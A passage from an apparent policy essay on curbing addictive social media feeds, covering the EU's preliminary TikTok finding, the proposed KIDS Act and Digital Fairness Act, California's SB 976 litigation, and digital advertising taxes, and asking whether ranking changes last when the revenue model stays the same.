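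TikTok's case shows how weak the evidence can be without such a measure. In November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not done enough about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok says it has models that break up such sequences, but Isola notes that TikTok's risk report does not specify how much repetition the company allows. The report cites removals of rule-breaking videos as evidence that its measures work, but removals don't measure how often TikTok repeatedly recommends videos that are allowed. The report also judges the tools TikTok gives users by how many people adopt them rather than by what those people then see.

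None of the three findings is a final decision. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports that November's preliminary finding against TikTok was the fifth, and that the earlier ones had led to no far-reaching consequences. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis for the Meta finding contestable and the announcement largely strategic and symbolic.

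The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which is enough to affect the company's decisions. If a company thinks it has a one in five chance of paying the full amount, its expected loss is 1.2% of a year's revenue. It would then accept a ranking change that cost 1% of revenue for one year, but not one that cost 1% every year. The Commission can also impose daily penalties on a company that fails to comply, which gives the company more reason to make a lasting change.

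### Proposals to limit addictive design

The EU's two new proposals are more specific. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The KIDS Act would prohibit social media and video platforms from using designs likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

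It would also keep people under 15 from opening their own accounts on services with certain risky features, including recommenders based on profiling, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. Parents could set up restricted accounts for children aged 13 and 14, limited to one hour a day on each service. That limit could change a platform's incentives without directly changing its ranking or prices, because the celebrity quarrel in the earlier example earns no extra ad money from someone who always stops after an hour. The platform would still want the child to come back every day and use the whole hour.

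The Digital Fairness Act would cover adults as well. It would require companies to provide an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could then protect people from designs that manipulate them into scrolling for longer, even when they pay nothing. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, but the European Parliament and national governments still have to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*).

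Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Mozilla's results give that objection some support. An off switch for autoplay should work, unlike a "not interested" button, but it helps only people who find and use it. Requiring such features to be off by default, as the Commission wants from Meta, would also cover everyone else.

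### Feeds for minors in the United States

California's SB 976 bans platforms from showing minors "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent. The law uses that term for feeds that choose posts using information about the user. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit declined to block the ban in a case brought by NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025). According to Project DisCo's *Case Note*, part of the law remained blocked after the ruling, and the restrictions applied only when a platform had "actual knowledge" that a user was a minor. As passed, the law requires platforms, from January 2027, to make a reasonable effort to work out who is a minor.

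In March 2026 the same court lifted much of an injunction against another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to defeat the law's requirement to estimate children's ages. Both rulings concern what California may enforce while the lawsuits continue, so courts could still strike down the laws.

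A rule about personalization is easier to check than a rule about engagement, because an auditor can see whether two new accounts get the same posts. But it doesn't change what the ranking optimizes for. A feed that showed every teenager in California the posts with the most replies would apparently comply with SB 976, even if most of those replies were insults. No one has yet published measurements of how minors' feeds changed under the California or New York law.

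### Taxes on digital advertising

Governments have also taxed platforms' revenue, though mainly to raise money from foreign technology companies that paid little tax locally. In 2019, France introduced a 3% tax on some digital revenue, including revenue from targeted advertising. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5% since January 2020, and Britain has taxed the revenue of search engines, social networks and marketplaces at 2% since April 2020. Maryland became the first US state to tax digital advertising, at rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's size, and has been defending the tax in court.

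Some countries have dropped these taxes. From 2016 until April 2025, India charged 6% on payments to foreign companies for online ads. Canada abandoned a 3% digital services tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

In November 2020 Google began adding 5% to advertisers' bills for ads shown in Austria and 2% for ads shown in Britain because of those countries' digital services taxes. If advertisers keep buying as many ads, Google earns as much from each ad as before, and the tax gives it no reason to change its rankings. If they spend less, each minute of users' attention becomes slightly less valuable to Google.

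Even a company that absorbed the whole tax would have little reason to change its feed. In the earlier example of a service with both ads and renewals, a flat tax put the lecture above the quarrel only at rates above 25%, far higher than the rate of any of these taxes. A company that uses one ranking for much of the world also would not redesign it for Austria's population of only about nine million.

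No published study appears to have compared feeds before and after one of these taxes. Germany has no such tax and shares a language with Austria, so the two countries would make a natural comparison, but only the platforms have the records from 2020. The theoretical case for taxing ads depends on much higher rates than governments have tried, or on a tax that companies cannot easily pass on, so the existing taxes provide almost no evidence about whether such a tax would work.

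### Would either change last?

If the revenue model stays the same, a ranking change that reduces revenue may not last. Suppose a platform lowers its weight on replies, and ad revenue falls by 1%. Over the next year, its engineers test ten small adjustments, each of which recovers a tenth of the loss by putting slightly more weight on posts that start arguments. Each adjustment passes its launch test, and by the end of the year the feed is back to what it was, though nobody decided to restore it. A regulator could easily miss this. X's penalty for "not interested" taps, for instance, rose in points but fell relative to likes, so the points alone would suggest that the penalty had become stronger.

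If the platform's revenue model rewarded the better feed, the same tests would help preserve that feed. This is the best argument for changing the revenue model, but there is little direct evidence of platforms improving a feed and then reversing the change. Facebook was reluctant to launch a fix that might reduce engagement, which is different from launching one and then withdrawing it. YouTube kept its watch-time ranking despite losing views, but that change could pay off later.

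The argument for changing the ranking directly is that a company can switch revenue models and still train its recommender on the same proxy. Netflix and Spotify rely on subscriptions but train on what people play, and Meta says its subscribers' feeds differ only in having no ads. If the Chinese platform had earned all its money from monthly fees but still trained on minutes watched, its recommender could have learned the same thing from the bedtime videos.
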